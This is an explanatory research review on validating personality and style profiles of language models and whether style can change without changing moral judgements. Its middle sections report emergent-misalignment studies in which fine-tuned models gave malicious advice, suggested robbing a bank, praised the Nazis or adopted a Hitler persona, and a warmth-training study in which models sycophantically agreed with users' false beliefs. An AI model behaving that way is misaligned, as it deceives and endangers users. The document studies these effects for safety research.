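Ten items with an average correlation of 0.30 give an alpha of 3/3.7, or 0.81. Forty items with an average correlation of only 0.10 give an alpha of 4/4.9, or 0.82. A developer can reach a respectable alpha just by writing more items, so the profile should include the average correlation as well.

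Response bias can also inflate alpha, so a useful extra check is to score the trait twice, once from the forward items and once from the reversed ones. Meyer and colleagues did this and found that even leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 had substantially different profiles depending on which items were scored.

Factor analysis then shows whether the items group into the intended traits. Contreras's questionnaire is a good example because it doesn't borrow human traits. Earlier questionnaires might have failed to predict models' behaviour only because words like "extraverted" describe people rather than chatbots. Contreras wrote 240 statements and 60 scenarios about things models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding detail nobody asked for. One statement reads "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

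The analysis kept 100 of the statements and found five factors:

- Responsiveness: adapts to the user and engages with the request
- Deference: keeps to what the user asked and withholds judgement
- Guardedness: refuses ambiguous requests and is cautious
- Boldness: is original, confident and opinionated
- Verbosity: adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help

Alpha was at least 0.93 for all five. To see whether the factors would reappear, Contreras analysed two sets of 15 runs separately and compared the loadings, which measure how strongly each item goes with a factor. Tucker's congruence coefficient summarises the match. If a and b are an item's loadings in the two analyses, it is

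sum of (a × b) / √(sum of a² × sum of b²)

Researchers usually treat factors as equivalent when the coefficient is 0.95 or more. Here the lowest was 0.957. But both sets of runs came from the same 25 models, so the match mainly shows that each model answered consistently. In a harder test, which left out developers, the coefficients for four of the factors stayed high. The coefficient for Verbosity, however, fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models. Researchers who tested models from a different group of companies might not have found that factor.

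Contreras also had to choose the number of factors. A standard automatic rule gave 19, but most were small and apparently due to the method, so Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five. This choice is defensible, but another researcher could have chosen differently. A stricter test of whether the five factors explain the answers gave a fit index of 0.528, or 0.646 in a more lenient version, both below the commonly used minimum of 0.90.

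Responsiveness is the most worrying factor for a style profile. It drew on 11 of the 12 topics that Contreras wrote items about, and Contreras describes it as a broad "good assistant" factor. A general good-to-bad dimension can therefore appear even when the items are about observable behaviour, and a developer should look for one before giving the factors stylistic names.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues left out alpha and factor analysis because nobody has established what a proper sample of language models would be. A developer with a dozen models would be wise to do the same.

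### Agreement between methods

A warmth questionnaire might be perfectly consistent and still measure how favourably models describe themselves rather than their warmth. To check this, the developer has to measure warmth in another way and compare the results. Agreement between different methods that are meant to measure the same construct is called convergent validity. The developer also needs discriminant validity, which is evidence that the warmth score doesn't merely repeat the score for something else.

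In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both at once with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. The smallest useful version has two traits and two methods. Here the traits are warmth, which is stylistic if the items describe wording, and the moral trait of harm-aversion, which is reluctance to cause harm or help others cause it. The methods are self-report and scoring by a judge model. The numbers are invented.

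| | Warmth, self-report | Harm-aversion, self-report | Warmth, judge | Harm-aversion, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, self-report | (0.90) | | | |
| Harm-aversion, self-report | 0.60 | (0.90) | | |
| Warmth, judge | 0.30 | 0.00 | (0.90) | |
| Harm-aversion, judge | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 | (0.90) |

The reliabilities, shown in brackets, are excellent. However, models' ratings of their own warmth correlate at only 0.30 with the judge's ratings of their warmth, while warmth and harm-aversion correlate at 0.60 when the same method measures both. The scores therefore mostly reflect the measurement method rather than the traits.

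To estimate how much the trait and the method each contribute to the scores, suppose that each score is the sum of a trait, a method effect and chance, that the two traits are unrelated, and that each method affects the scores for both traits equally. Two scores for the same trait by different methods then share only the trait, so their correlation gives the trait's share of the variation, which is 30%. Two scores for different traits by the same method share only the method effect, which accounts for 60% by the same reasoning. The remaining 10% is chance. The method effect could be a habit of giving flattering answers in self-report, and a halo effect in the judge's scores.

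In a good matrix, by contrast, the two warmth scores might correlate at 0.70, and so might the two harm-aversion scores, while every correlation between a warmth score and a harm-aversion score would stay near 0.10.

The zeros in the table also matter, because if warm models really did tend to avoid harm, self-reported warmth would correlate with the judge's harm-aversion scores even though the methods differ. Suppose every correlation between warmth and harm-aversion in the good matrix were 0.45 instead of 0.10, whether or not the two scores came from the same method. The two warmth scores, at 0.70, would still agree with each other better than with harm-aversion. Since sharing a method would make no difference, the link between the traits would probably be a fact about the models rather than a fault in the instrument.

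This works only if the methods are different enough. Contreras built a matrix from the new questionnaire and the Big Five Inventory, but both are self-report, so they could share response biases. Even small changes of format can affect the results. The statements and scenarios in Contreras's questionnaire covered the same 12 topics, yet the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.067.

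Self-reports and a judge model's scores may also be too similar to serve as independent checks, because language models produce both. On Responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the scores of three judge models but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against judge models would have missed this weaker agreement with people. The judges and the people agreed with each other at 0.59. If all three sets of scores reflected a single shared quality, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The shortfall suggests that the models and the judges share some idea of a good assistant that people don't. Accounting for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't remove the link between the self-reports and the judges' scores. With only 25 models, the shortfall could still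 be chance, and the test comparing 0.53 with 0.18 only just reached significance.

It is therefore worth adding human ratings or simple counts as a third method, at least for a sample of the replies.

### Correcting for unreliability

Noise in either score pulls a correlation towards zero. If a warmth score is partly random, its random part can't correlate with anything, so two measures of the same trait may seem to disagree when they are only imprecise. Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

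corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Suppose that self-reported warmth and a judge's warmth scores correlate at 0.50, with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70. Even if the underlying qualities were identical, the expected correlation would be at most √(0.80 × 0.70), or about 0.75. Dividing 0.50 by this maximum gives a corrected correlation of about 0.67, so the methods agree better than they seem to.

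The correction assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated and that the reliability estimates are accurate. If response bias has inflated alpha, the developer will correct too little.

Low reliabilities cause a different problem, because the correction can make an uncertain correlation look strong. In Contreras's results, self-reported verbosity correlated at 0.40 with people's ratings, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.70. The correction raises the correlation to 0.71, but dividing both ends of the interval by the same amount gives roughly −0.3 to 1.2, and a correlation can't exceed 1. The correction adds no information, so a profile should always give the uncorrected figure and its interval too.

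The correction makes little difference for three of the other factors. Guardedness goes from −0.14 to −0.18, Deference from −0.10 to −0.18, and Boldness from 0.10 to 0.14. Noise in the ratings is therefore not a good explanation for the lack of agreement on these traits.

### Separation from moral scores

The developer of a style profile hopes to find little correlation between style scores and moral scores. But unreliable scores tend to correlate weakly with everything, so a low correlation alone doesn't show that the profile measures style separately from moral positions.

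If warmth and harm-aversion truly correlate at 0.60, but the warmth score has a reliability of 0.40 and the harm-aversion score 0.30, the expected observed correlation is 0.60 × √(0.40 × 0.30), or 0.21. The developer might report that the instrument separates style from morals when it only measures both badly. Although noise makes it harder to show that two methods agree, it makes two traits look more separate, so a careless developer has little reason to check for it.

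A small sample makes this worse. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.21 has a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.56. Even if the observed correlation were zero, a developer would need about 97 unrelated models to keep the interval within 0.2 of zero, which is more than most could find.

Low correlations can have other causes too. If nearly every model refuses the harmful requests in a moral test, the models' scores will be almost the same, leaving little variation for warmth to correlate with. Or warmth might go with moral strictness in one developer's models and with leniency in another's, so that the two patterns cancel out. Plotting the models' warmth against their moral scores, with a different colour for each developer, would reveal either problem.

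Goyanes, Domínguez-Díaz and de Marcos (2025) examined the personality traits and political attitudes of 14 models. *Style over Story*, by Jung and colleagues, reports that the study found only weak links between broad personality measures and political attitudes, but much stronger links between those attitudes and variables about political background. The stronger links suggest that the political scores aren't pure noise, which wouldn't correlate with anything. The weak links seem encouraging for measuring personality separately, but with 14 models, even an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5 in either direction. The links could also look weak because response bias made up most of the differences between the models' personality scores.

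Before treating a low correlation as evidence of separation, a developer should show that both scores are reliable, that the models differ on both, and that the moral score correlates with another measure of the same moral trait. Crossed designs, which change the verdict but not the style, give even better evidence because they test the scorer directly and don't require dozens of models.

### Predicting behaviour

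The last check is whether the profile predicts how a model behaves when nobody is asking about its personality. Most published tests of this have looked at questionnaires, and they found that questionnaire scores predict behavior poorly.

Contreras wrote 20 realistic requests and collected five replies to each request from each of the 25 models. One request, for example, was for restaurant recommendations, which gave the model a chance to be opinionated. The three judge models scored all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

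| Factor | Self-report and people | Judges and people | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

On average, people's ratings correlated at 0.51 with the judges' scores and 0.09 with the models' descriptions of themselves. Guardedness is the most informative trait because people and judges agreed on it most, which shows that the models differed in how cautious they were. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it much more guarded than average.

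Even self-reported verbosity, which was a partial success, correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote. The judges' verbosity scores correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges may have scored verbosity mostly by length, while people also considered whether the extra words were useful. If so, a judge's scores could predict word count very well without measuring what users mean when they call a model long-winded.

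Contreras's results make human trait words an unlikely explanation for the gap. The survey format might still explain it, since models may take on a different character in a survey than in a chat. Some traits may also have had little chance to show in the 20 requests.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared questionnaires with behaviour in tasks from psychology. They gave 12 chat models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-control, and then measured:

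- risk-taking, in a game where the player turns over cards that win or lose points
- social bias, by having the model match names from different groups with good or bad words
- honesty, by checking how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it stayed the same when the model reconsidered
- sycophancy, by checking whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed

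Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model reached 82% and was the only one clearly above chance. None of the models tested were reasoning models, and most are now well out of date.

However, the direction found in humans may be the wrong standard. Chance alone would make about 5% of the links significant at the usual threshold, so 24% suggests that the questionnaires did carry some information about behaviour. But it wasn't the information a psychologist would expect, so someone who read the scores as they would a person's would often be misled.

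Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable. This greatly raised the models' agreeableness scores but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave way to a user about a moral dilemma. Han and colleagues see this as a gap between what models say about themselves and what they do. Another reading is possible because agreeableness includes both a pleasant tone and a readiness to give way. The instruction might have made the models sound friendlier without changing their moral answers, as a purely stylistic change would. None of the tasks scored tone, so we can't check this reading against the study's results.

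The tests of sexism, racism and morality did no better. Jung, Lutz and colleagues paired each questionnaire with a task that a user might really set:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers compared how often the letters used words linked to gender stereotypes.
- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race, and the researchers compared how well off those neighbourhoods were.
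- For morality, the models gave advice on dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work, and GPT-4o judged which moral values the advice supported.

Scores on the questionnaires correlated with each other much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. But the questionnaire scores had negative or only weakly positive correlations with the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet its letters for women were full of phrases such as "warm and generous spirit". Campbell and Fiske's matrix helps explain the difference. The sexism and racism scores came from the same method, so a shared reluctance to agree with offensive statements could produce the 0.47 correlation on its own.

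The exact correlations are uncertain because this part of the study used one task per questionnaire and only 16 models. But the results are a good reason not to use a moral questionnaire as the only moral score when checking a style profile. If the moral score doesn't reflect how a model treats people, we can't tell from its lack of correlation with warmth whether warmth and morals are separate.

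A profile based on scored replies should be easier to validate, since it starts from behaviour, but it still needs testing on new material. A developer could build the profile from household and office questions, then check whether the models with the highest humour scores also make the most jokes in tutoring sessions. It would help to have people rate some of the tutoring replies, because an automated judge that confuses length with verbosity will make the same mistake on both sets of replies.

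### What to publish with a profile

At a minimum, a published profile should include:

- the exact model versions, dates, languages, instructions and settings, with the number of runs and wordings
- each score with its standard deviation across runs and, separately, across wordings
- the reliability of every score, including the moral ones, and how the developer calculated it
- for each questionnaire scale, the average correlation between items, alpha, and separate scores from forward and reversed items
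- the number of models and developers, and how the main results change when each developer is left out
- a matrix with at least one stylistic trait, one moral trait and two different methods, with both raw and corrected correlations and intervals for the raw ones
- the change in each style score when the moral verdict changes and the style doesn't
- a prediction tested on requests that played no part in building the profile, with human ratings of at least a sample of the replies
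- any scales, items or models that the developer dropped, and the reasons

If there are too few models for useful correlations, the developer should leave out the matrix and say so. The developer should then describe the profile as a record of how particular models answered particular requests.

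## Whether style and morals come apart inside a model

Suppose a warmth scale passes all of these checks. It gives the two warm answers about the dying father the same score, and its scores don't correlate with the models' moral scores. The developer then trains a model to be warmer, and the new version starts telling users that the lie is fine. The scale is still accurate, because the model did become warmer. A moral test would correctly show the change in its verdict.

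A developer may be able to score a model's style and morals separately without being able to change one and leave the other alone. Similarly, a doctor can measure a child's height and weight separately, but a child who grows taller usually gets heavier too.

Comparing finished models doesn't settle the second claim either, even when personality and political scores are only weakly related. If training for warmth always made models more lenient about lying, one company might notice and train the leniency out while another left it in. Their models would be equally warm but differ in leniency, so the two traits could look unrelated. To find out whether they are connected, researchers have to change one and measure whether the other changes. They have done this by training models on new examples, telling them to play characters, and adjusting their internal activity.

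### Training on unpopular tastes

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write code with security flaws. Evans recounts in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that the model then gave malicious advice on other subjects and sometimes praised the Nazis. Broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow data is called emergent misalignment. OpenAI got a similar effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user needed money quickly, ordinary GPT-4o suggested freelancing first, while the fine-tuned version suggested robbing a bank.

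The training examples in both cases were bad in themselves. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, used examples that contained only tastes. Woodruff had noticed that models already misaligned by other training, on medical disinformation for instance, tended to like music, art and atmospheres that most people dislike. The experiment tested whether the link also ran the other way:

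1. Woodruff picked some unpopular preferences and had Claude Sonnet 4 write more.
2. In each training example, a user asked an open question about taste, and the reply gave an unpopular preference. No reply disobeyed the user or recommended anything harmful.
3. Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these examples.
4. The new model then answered the questions from the original study of emergent misalignment, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and how to make a quick buck.

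On average, 15.9% of its answers were misaligned, or about one in six.

A control dataset contained popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and just as forcefully. Woodruff also made four datasets with longer answers that explained the preference, one for each combination of popular or unpopular and strongly or mildly expressed. Unpopular preferences caused misalignment even when stated mildly and explained at length, while popular ones caused notably less. The results were similar for a second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

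The control is good evidence that stating a preference isn't enough to cause the effect. It is weaker evidence that unpopularity is the cause, because unpopular answers probably also differ more from the model's original answers, so training on them may change the model more. Both models are old, but Evans told Qureshi that more capable models don't seem to be immune to emergent misalignment.

### Other harmless training data

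In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) fine-tuned a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, on 200 answers that were correct and harmless but scatological. One, for example, suggested manure as a way for a farmer to improve crops. Bostock then asked the model eight standard questions 200 times each. It rarely gave harmful answers, but it did so more often than the original model or a control trained on ordinary answers to the same training questions. In one harmful answer, it encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products. This was an afternoon's work on one small model, so the result is much weaker than Woodruff's.

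Swearing is closer to a purely stylistic trait. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a researcher had a model rewrite factual answers on Wikipedia topics to include plenty of swearing without changing the facts. The same model and a second one then screened out rewrites that insulted the reader or added claims. The researcher fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the remaining rewrites, about 2,000 in total.

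The fine-tuned model was much ruder, and the judge model rated many of its answers as misaligned. Some of these ratings were due to the swearing, which lowered the judge's scores even after the researcher told it to ignore tone. The researcher read the 75 worst-rated answers and found only 10 that were clearly malicious and two that were merely selfish. A model trained on the original, polite answers gave no malicious ones. The swearing model's politics may also have shifted. Many of its plans for ruling the world were far-left policies, such as a global minimum wage and a near-total ban on fossil fuels, though its training data contained no arguments for them.

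Betley, Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, including a favourite soup and a favourite composer. Each fact fits many people, but the full set fits Adolf Hitler. According to Qureshi's interview, the model then said its name was Adolf Hitler, correctly named his mother and expressed his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the data. The method also worked with American presidents, including early ones about whom far less has been written.

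### Three explanations

One explanation is that the model infers what kind of author would write the training examples, then writes as that author would on other subjects too. This fits the idea that a pretrained model can imitate many characters and that post-training selects one. Each new example shifts the odds between characters:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the example from character A / probability from character B)

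As an invented example, suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to being an ordinary assistant and 1% to being a provocative contrarian. If the contrarian is ten times as likely as the assistant to praise some disliked music, one answer praising it raises the contrarian's probability to about 9%, a second to 50% and a third to 91%. Many weak clues can also amount to strong evidence. If 90 independent facts are each only 1.2 times as likely to come from Hitler as from someone else, they multiply the odds that the source is Hitler by 1.2⁹⁰, or about 13 million.

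Another possibility is that norms of taste and morality share a representation, so that training a model towards bad taste also moves it towards bad conduct. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found similar sharing between other kinds of value. Some models rated well-formed sentences as less grammatical if they described a moral wrong, and objects as worth less if someone used them to cause harm. When the researchers removed the direction in the models' internal activity that represented moral value, the ratings of grammar and price became more accurate. However, that study showed morals influencing other judgements, while explaining Woodruff's result this way would require taste to influence morals.

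The last explanation, that any fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training, has some truth to it. In a comment on Bostock's post, Evans notes that even benign data can produce misaligned answers 1–2% of the time on these tests. But that rate is far below Woodruff's 15.9%.

A more careful version of the claim is that the damage depends on how much the fine-tuning changes the model. Bostock's figures seem to support this. Loss measures how improbable the training text is under the model, and a loss of L corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L) for each word or part of a word. The scatological answers started at a loss of about 6 (a probability of 0.25%) and the control answers at about 3 (5%). Both ended at about 1 (37%), so the loss fell further in the scatological training.

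*Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* is evidence against this version. It rewrites the scatological answers in the language of a spiritual tradition that regards everything as one awareness, so the farmer spreading manure becomes consciousness fertilising itself. Training on these answers started at an even higher loss, about 7, but didn't make the model as harmful. If a large change were enough to cause the harm, these answers should have made the model at least as harmful.

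The biographical facts favour the first explanation, because neither damaged safety training nor a general sense of bad taste would lead a model to give the name of Hitler's mother. Woodruff's result is harder to classify, since a liking for ugly buildings doesn't imply any single person, and a mild, well-explained preference doesn't sound especially provocative. The first two explanations may also overlap, because a model could represent a "bad character" with one internal direction that combines bad taste and bad morals.

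### Experiments that would separate them

Readers of Woodruff's and Bostock's posts suggested several tests. These are the results that each explanation would most naturally predict:

| Training data | Inferred author | Shared norms | Weakened safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular tastes, stated with embarrassment | Less misalignment, since the author seems honest and not provocative | About as much as before | About as much, if the answers are as improbable |
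| Praise for Taylor Swift on a doom-metal forum | Some, since the author seems to be provoking the other fans | Little, if the norm is general popularity | Some, if the answers are improbable there |
| Popular and unpopular tastes with equal starting loss | More from the unpopular tastes | More from the unpopular tastes | Equal amounts |

A researcher could also measure the model's internal directions for harmfulness and refusal before and after training it on unpopular tastes. A stronger harmfulness direction would suggest a shared representation, while a weaker refusal direction would suggest damaged safety training. Another test would be to remove the moral direction, as Cho and colleagues did, before the same training. If the misalignment mostly disappeared, the shared representation would be the likely cause.

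One reader of Woodruff's note asked whether the fine-tuned model had learned to give evil answers or only unpopular ones, since robbing people is both evil and unpopular. Telling these apart requires questions where the popular answer is the worse one. When the reader asked Claude for examples, it suggested "follow your passion", which it described as popular but poor career advice. A model that has learned to give unpopular answers should call this advice overrated, while one that has learned to give bad advice should recommend it.

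### Telling a model to have a personality

Changing a model's character takes fewer resources with a prompt than with training. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 500 personas, each a random combination of age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and Big Five profile. The researchers chose 131 quarrels that had divided human readers, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Under each persona, the models scored every quarrel from 1 (the writer is to blame) to 5 (the others are).

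Ideology and personality affected the scores most. Open and agreeable characters blamed the writer less, and conscientious ones more. Because the researchers combined the attributes at random, differences in ideology are unlikely to explain the effect of personality. But personality changed the degree of blame. GPT-4o averaged 2.86 with no character, and every group of characters also averaged below 3, so they all leaned towards blaming the writer. Only Qwen3 differed notably from the other models.

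Personality also affected whether characters kept their verdicts when they argued, which asking a single moral question would not reveal. When characters disagreed, the researchers had them debate for up to five rounds. Agreeable and open characters reached agreement more often. When a debate ended in agreement, disagreeable characters were more likely to have kept their original answer.

Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality-based alignment of large language models and its impact on moral judgment*, tested one trait at a time. They told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 to be high or low on each of the six HEXACO factors, then asked whether they would sacrifice one person to save several in 60 dilemmas. With three versions of each prompt for gender, this took 6,480 separate conversations. The researchers also put the dilemmas to 215 people and compared the 27% who scored highest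 on each factor with the 27% who scored lowest. These are the percentages of dilemmas in which each group chose the sacrifice, first for low scorers and then for high:

| Trait | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | ERNIE 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | 51 → 45 | 99 → 27 | 97 → 13 | 100 → 45 |
| Agreeableness | 44 → 54 | 98 → 30 | 74 → 15 | 95 → 53 |
| Conscientiousness | 50 → 55 | 68 → 47 | 28 → 19 | 83 → 67 |
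| Extraversion | 44 → 59 | 26 → 56 | 17 → 32 | 88 → 88 |
| Emotionality | 48 → 51 | 36 → 51 | 26 → 8 | 58 → 89 |
| Openness | 47 → 64 | 47 → 46 | 34 → 19 | 49 → 73 |

The largest shifts are the least surprising, because a prompt for low Honesty-Humility describes a character without honesty or fairness, which is a moral instruction. In half the dilemmas, the sacrifice would also save the character's own life, which might well appeal to someone greedy. *When AI “possesses” personality*, a companion study by Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025), likewise found that telling models to be good or evil changed their moral judgements.

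Extraversion is more interesting because it is mostly a matter of manner. Telling GPT-3.5 to be talkative, sociable and cheerful, instead of the opposite, more than doubled how often it chose the sacrifice. But the prompt also described a character who isn't passive. Choosing the sacrifice in these dilemmas always means agreeing to act, so a passive character would choose it less often, whatever its morals. Testing a prompt that mentioned only talkativeness and cheerfulness would show whether style has an effect of its own.

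Developers can't reliably predict these side effects from what is known about people. Agreeable people chose the sacrifice slightly more often than disagreeable people, but all three models did the reverse. The same prompt for high Emotionality made ERNIE choose the sacrifice more often and GPT-4 less often. However, these are old models playing extreme characters, and making the tone of a model's default persona slightly warmer might not change its verdicts at all.

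### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) came closer to changing style alone in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to sound like a close, supportive friend without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and tested the original and fine-tuned models on questions with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

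The warm models made mistakes 7.43 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and to 11 points when users stated a false belief. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model agrees.

Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible:

- Three models trained on cold, concise rewrites of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning in general wasn't the problem.
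- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test.
- Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap to 6.99 points.

In a 2025 preprint of the study, the researchers also prompted two of the models to be warm, without extra training. Accuracy tended to fall, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than with training.

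None of the questions asked for a moral judgment, so the study doesn't show that warm models judge lying differently. But the warm models did tell people comforting falsehoods, which is at least close to a change in honesty. They also agreed with users more, so adjusting a warmth score for agreement could remove some of the warmth itself.

The rewrites may not have been purely stylistic, though. The instructions asked for contractions and an informal tone, but also for reassurance and for "validating their feelings". A model trained to validate users' feelings could easily learn to validate their beliefs too. Training one model on sympathetic wording and another on validation would show which reduces accuracy. If it is mostly the validation, developers might be able to make a model warm without making it much less accurate.

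### Moving traits with persona vectors

Training and prompts are blunt tools, since a developer can't see what else they change. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, act on a model's internal activity directly. As Evans, one of the co-authors, explained to Qureshi, comparing examples with and without a trait yields something like a dial for that trait. In its simplest form, the calculation is

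vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

new activity = old activity + strength × vector

In what researchers call steering, a positive strength increases the trait and a negative one decreases it. *VSPO* (2026) describes how others have used persona vectors for traits such as sycophancy and harmfulness to detect shifts in a model's personality and to counteract them during or after training.

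If the vectors for two traits are at right angles, moving along one doesn't move the model along the other. Cosine similarity measures this, with 0 for a right angle, 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. Researchers disagree about how close to 0 the similarities between personality traits are. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that most trait vectors are roughly at right angles, while *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Bhandari and colleagues in which the Big Five directions depended on one another.

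Even related vectors may have fairly separate effects. *PERSONA* found a correlation of 0.601 between its "nervous" and "careless" vectors, but steering a model to be more nervous raised its carelessness only 18% as much as its nervousness. Whether a side effect of that size is acceptable depends on the trait affected. A developer who made a model warmer might not mind a slight increase in emoji use, but would mind the same increase in willingness to deceive.

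*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that removing the overlap between the Big Five vectors by forcing them to be at right angles made steering much less effective. The vectors apparently shared something the model needed to express the traits coherently. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* notes that Frising and Balcells found directions for the Big Five that were good at detecting traits but weaker at steering them. A developer could therefore have an excellent internal measure of agreeableness and still be unable to adjust it cleanly.

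Style seems to be the easiest thing to steer. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), cues for style and format had some of the strongest effects at modest steering strengths, while effects on personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and faded sooner as the strength increased. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to change only formatting, but a strong effect on style could still come with a weaker one on morals. The direct test would be to steer a model towards warmth at several strengths, give it mirrored moral claims at each, and see whether its verdicts change before its answers stop making sense.

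### Cases where style changed and morals held

The warmth study has one of the better examples of style changing without morals. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so their position on what they should help with seems unchanged, even though they became less accurate. However, if the originals already refused nearly all harmful requests, the test would have missed a slight weakening of that position. Style can also change with little effect on accuracy, since cold training made the models blunter without causing many more mistakes.

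In Li and colleagues' table, ERNIE chose the sacrifice in 88% of dilemmas whether its prompt called for high or low extraversion. But the low-extraversion prompt had little effect. ERNIE scored 3.89 for extraversion on a five-point questionnaire with that prompt and 4.19 with no personality prompt, so the comparison is a weak test of whether changing a model's style changes its moral choices.

The GPT-3.5 result on openness is more convincing. Raters gave its stories 1.40 out of 5 for openness under one prompt and 4.33 under the other, yet it chose the sacrifice in nearly the same share of dilemmas, 47% and 46%. Even so, these averages could hide changes that cancel out. Switching six verdicts from yes to no and six others from no to yes would leave the average unchanged, so a developer who wants to know whether a model's morals have changed should compare its answers dilemma by dilemma.

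## Reading a profile without mistaking tone for values

People can misread even an accurate profile. A company that learns a model writes clear, sympathetic answers may assume the model also gives good moral advice, though nobody has tested the advice. A user whose chatbot turns curt after an update may conclude that its values have changed too.

### Good prose and good moral judgement

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) asked 286 American adults to compare GPT-4's moral explanations with those of university students. The ten scenarios included crimes, such as a robbery at gunpoint, and breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each scenario, participants read two explanations of why the act was or wasn't wrong, without knowing that a computer had written one. They then chose the better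 explanation on each of ten qualities, or said they had no preference.

GPT-4 won on seven of the ten. The average participant picked it as more intelligent in 3.0 more pairs than they picked the student. Its lead was 2.4 pairs for rationality and 1.2 for virtue, and there was no difference in compassion. The researchers gave the students an advantage by choosing the best explanations from a class of 68 and using GPT-4's first attempt every time.

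In the robbery scenario, both explanations condemned the robber. The student wrote that he had "hurt an innocent man", and GPT-4 wrote of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Since the verdicts were the same, anyone who found GPT-4 more virtuous here may have thought it gave a better reason, or may have been impressed by its vocabulary.

Aharoni and colleagues removed some differences in style by correcting the grammar of both sets of explanations, deleting phrases such as "In my opinion", and telling GPT-4 to stay under 600 characters. They chose not to match the lengths exactly, because that might have changed GPT-4's ordinary tone, and its explanations were still a quarter longer on average. When participants later learned that a computer had written half of the explanations, 70% said that the two kinds differed in word choice, and 70% said that they differed in length.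 The researchers accept that style and content may be hard to separate, since readers use word choice to work out what a writer means. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, argues that style makes the models seem morally superior.

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people slightly preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary people. They then compared GPT-4o with an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated his advice and GPT-4o's on 50 dilemmas. The raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, though not significantly more nuanced. Because a columnist and a chatbot write very differently, people who preferred GPT-4o's advice may have preferred the way it was written.

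Readers don't always favour the model. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people rated how far they agreed with justifications written by humans and by two GPT-3.5 models, and showed no overall preference. Those models wrote less polished prose than GPT-4, so the result fits the idea that polish affects agreement. But they probably reasoned less well too, which could also explain it.

Liking a model may also affect how moral it seems. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 758 people who imagined asking a chatbot about a moral dilemma. Those who found chatbots more likeable and intelligent also thought them more capable of moral judgement. This is a correlation, so people may instead like a chatbot because they think it is moral.

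A developer could separate prose from reasons by swapping them. An editor rewrites the student's reasons in GPT-4's manner and GPT-4's reasons in the student's, and new participants compare the results. If the two influences simply add up, then

lead with original prose = effect of reasons + effect of prose

lead with swapped prose = effect of reasons − effect of prose

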